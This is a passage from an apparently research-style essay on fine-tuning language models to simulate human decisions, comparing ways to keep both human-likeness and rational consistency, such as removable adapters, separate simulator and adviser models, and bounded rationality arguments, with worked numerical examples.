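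Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum of two changes:

gain on the new task + change in older skills

By this measure, the gentler settings were better by 8.24 points (9.27 − 1.03). A developer could apply the same rule to human data by treating fit to people as the new task and counting consistency among the older skills, but nobody has reported doing so.

The training settings could also affect spillover. Milano and Marocco made three passes through their data with a learning rate of 0.0002, while Oh and Gobet made one pass at 0.00005. Their adapters differ in other ways, so these numbers are not fully comparable, but repeating the depression experiment with fewer passes or a lower learning rate would show how much of the spillover was necessary.

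Another remedy is to mix examples of the model's existing behaviour into the training data. de la Fuente and Conmy worked with a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on answers written by Claude to give it a particular philosophical outlook. This training lowered its scores on difficult science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests recovered most of the loss and kept the new behaviour. Adding those answers only after the main training also restored the scores, but weakened the new behaviour. Using another Claude model's answers to the same requests did not restore the scores at all.

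Records of human choices are also text that the model did not write, so the same mixture might protect a model trained on them. But the researchers did not use human choices, and Centaur kept its scores without the mixture. The small size of its adapter may have been enough to protect it, or something else about its training may have done so.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but this does not make it a good way to protect human-likeness. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on science questions with each method. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that the original had used for the task, compared with 52% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement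 learning model also kept more of its older skills. The study tested only one small model, and Joshi and colleagues give reason to think that gentler supervised training would narrow the gap.

More important for simulation, the model that kept more skills had moved further from the original's output probabilities. A model can still do a task after its probabilities for the possible answers have changed greatly. Fit to human behaviour depends on those probabilities, so tests of older skills can miss a loss of human-likeness.

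### Separate models and removable adapters

The simplest way to have both is to use two models, as Liu and colleagues proposed. One simulates people and the other gives advice, so neither needs to be both human-like and consistent. Both kinds of model already exist, and Oh and Gobet show that the simulator can need little computing power. With a large enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted new participants in the Psych-101 experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Their models each took between 3 and 49 hours to train on one graphics processor.

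However, a small simulator is a poor choice for new experiments. The scores of the eight models that were easiest to compare differed by only 0.028 on familiar experiments but by 0.244 on new ones, where the largest model in each family did best.

A removable adapter such as Centaur's does the same job with one set of original weights. By design, nothing the adapter learned can affect the answers while it is off, so spillover and forgetting are then impossible.

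An experiment is needed to measure how consistent the model is when the adapter is on. The base model is not a good adviser because it only continues text, so a practical system would need either a second adapter for advice or a simulation adapter trained on top of a finished assistant. Binz and colleagues trained one kind of adapter and Gao and colleagues trained the other, but on different models.

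### One model with two modes

A user could also specify in the prompt which role a single model should play. This removes the direct conflict, because requests for simulation and for advice are then different prompts. The model doesn't have to recognise the purpose perfectly. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, a model takes the sure sum 80% of the time when it simulates people and 2% of the time when it advises. If it is unsure of the purpose, it mixes the two rates.

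| Probability the model gives to the right purpose | Negative log-likelihood when simulating | Expected value forgone when advising |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 82 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 6 |

At 90%, the simulation is already almost as good as it can be. Advice needs a clearer signal, because even a small chance that the model takes the human role noticeably increases the loss.

Existing models don't have separate human-like and consistent modes, and prompts alone have not created them. Telling post-trained models to predict a human did not close their gap with base models in strategic games, and descriptions of the participant hardly improved predictions in Psych-201. When Milano and Marocco told an ordinary Qwen model to act paranoid, it mixed suspicious statements with reminders that it was an AI.

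A developer could create the modes by training one model on human records labeled as simulations and rational answers labeled as advice. The experiment with boxed answers suggests that a habit learned in one context can stay largely within that context. The training method is still a proposal, because none of the studies in the first table tried it with human choices and rational answers.

### An adviser that reads the simulation

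Tang and colleagues tested a design in which a fine-tuned model answers first, and its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, then reads that answer and writes the final one. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the parent alone solved 11.3%, the fine-tuned model 56.0% and the pair 53.8%. The pair also recovered about 94% of the general skills lost in fine-tuning.

The two models do not need to be related. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the answers of a small model trained on nutrition reduced its average error from 17.44 to 14.08, which was lower than either model's error alone. A company could therefore pair a strong commercial assistant with a small simulator of human behaviour without access to the assistant's weights.

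Nobody has tested this with a model trained on human choices, and there is reason to expect problems. Tang and colleagues told the parent to treat the first answer as helpful unless it contained concrete errors. That is sensible for a maths solution, but a simulated human choice is a forecast of what someone will do, so the adviser should not treat it as a suggestion. Even with the right instructions, the adviser's answers might shift towards the simulated choice, as the models' answers in the auction shifted towards the human record.

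### Post-training that keeps the base model's fit

Binz and colleagues call for post-training methods that keep the base model's fit to human behaviour and add the practical benefits of an assistant, but they did not develop one. Centaur's better fit on new tasks suggests that such a method may be possible, although Centaur is not an assistant.

Such a method could limit the damage directly. Joshi and colleagues also describe a rule that picks the settings with the largest gain on the new task among those that lose no more than a fixed amount of older skill. A developer could replace the limit on lost skill with a limit on the rise in negative log-likelihood on human records. Because records of experiments look very different from requests to an assistant, it may be possible to change the model's answers to requests without changing its predictions on the records.

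An assistant should preserve the base model's fit to human data when it continues a human record, but its probabilities should be free to change when someone asks for help. If the base model would repeat a human error in reply to a request for advice, a good assistant has to reply differently.

### What the model is for

A model that simulates people should reproduce their errors, because a simulated market or election without those errors will give the wrong result. It does not need to be consistent where people are not. A model that advises people has a harder task, because it should predict the user's errors without making them itself.

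Suppose a user wants to save money and could follow one of two plans. A strict plan saves $1,000 a year but only 40% of people like this user keep to it. An easier plan saves $700, and 80% keep to it. Anyone who gives up saves nothing. The value of recommending a plan is

probability that the user keeps to it × amount saved

which is $400 for the strict plan and $560 for the easier one. An adviser that expects people to behave rationally will assume the user keeps to either plan and recommend the strict one. An adviser that shares the user's overconfidence will make the same mistake. The right recommendation needs an accurate forecast of human behaviour and a consistent calculation that uses it.

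Human-likeness and consistency therefore support each other here, as long as the forecast and the decision stay separate. This is a reason to want both in one system, even if that system contains two models.

The adviser also has to separate errors from tastes. A dislike of risk can be a taste, which a good adviser should respect. A preference that reverses when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains is more likely to be an error. The adviser can check by describing the choice in several ways and seeing which preferences stay the same, or by explaining the inconsistency and asking whether the person stands by both answers. Some people will still stand by both of their answers to Kahneman and Tversky's questions, and an adviser that overruled them would be taking a side in the dispute about independence.

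### Are human shortcuts errors at all?

Some departures from the textbook standard may be good ways to use limited time and attention. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this view in 2020 under the name resource-rational analysis. On their account, a person should pick the way of deciding that has the highest

expected value of the resulting choice − cost of thinking

Suppose comparing every phone contract takes two hours and saves $30 on average over taking the one a friend suggests. Someone who values an hour at $20 is better off taking the friend's recommendation. If such shortcuts are sensible, training a model to copy them looks less harmful.

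But a model's limits differ from a person's. It can compare the contracts in seconds for a few cents, so copying the shortcut would lose the user $30 and save almost no effort. Centaur, for example, has a superhuman memory for digits. Models also have limits, since long reasoning costs money and the labels of the options can sway their answers, but the best shortcuts for those limits are probably not the ones that suit people. This supports the view of Liu and colleagues that only simulators should keep such habits.

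This reply does not fully answer a different argument for simple rules, made by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. He argues that they can be more accurate than elaborate methods when evidence is scarce, even if thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose a new shop has four days of sales, and daily sales have a standard deviation of 20. Using the average of those four days to estimate the shop's long-run average gives an expected squared error of 20²/4, or 100. Suppose also that shops' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 8 around the regional average. Ignoring the four days and guessing the regional average gives an expected squared error of 8², or 64, which is lower whether a person or a computer makes the estimate.

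A consistent reasoner can do better still by combining the two sources with Bayes' rule. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error falls to

1 / (1/64 + 1/100) = 39

A model doesn't need to imitate the manager when the structure of the problem is known. But the calculation depends on knowing that shops' averages vary by 8. In many real decisions nobody knows such numbers, and a rule that people have refined through long experience may beat a calculation based on a bad guess. Human choices can then be useful evidence for an adviser as well as for a simulator. Comparing the results of following the rule and following the calculation would show which works better.
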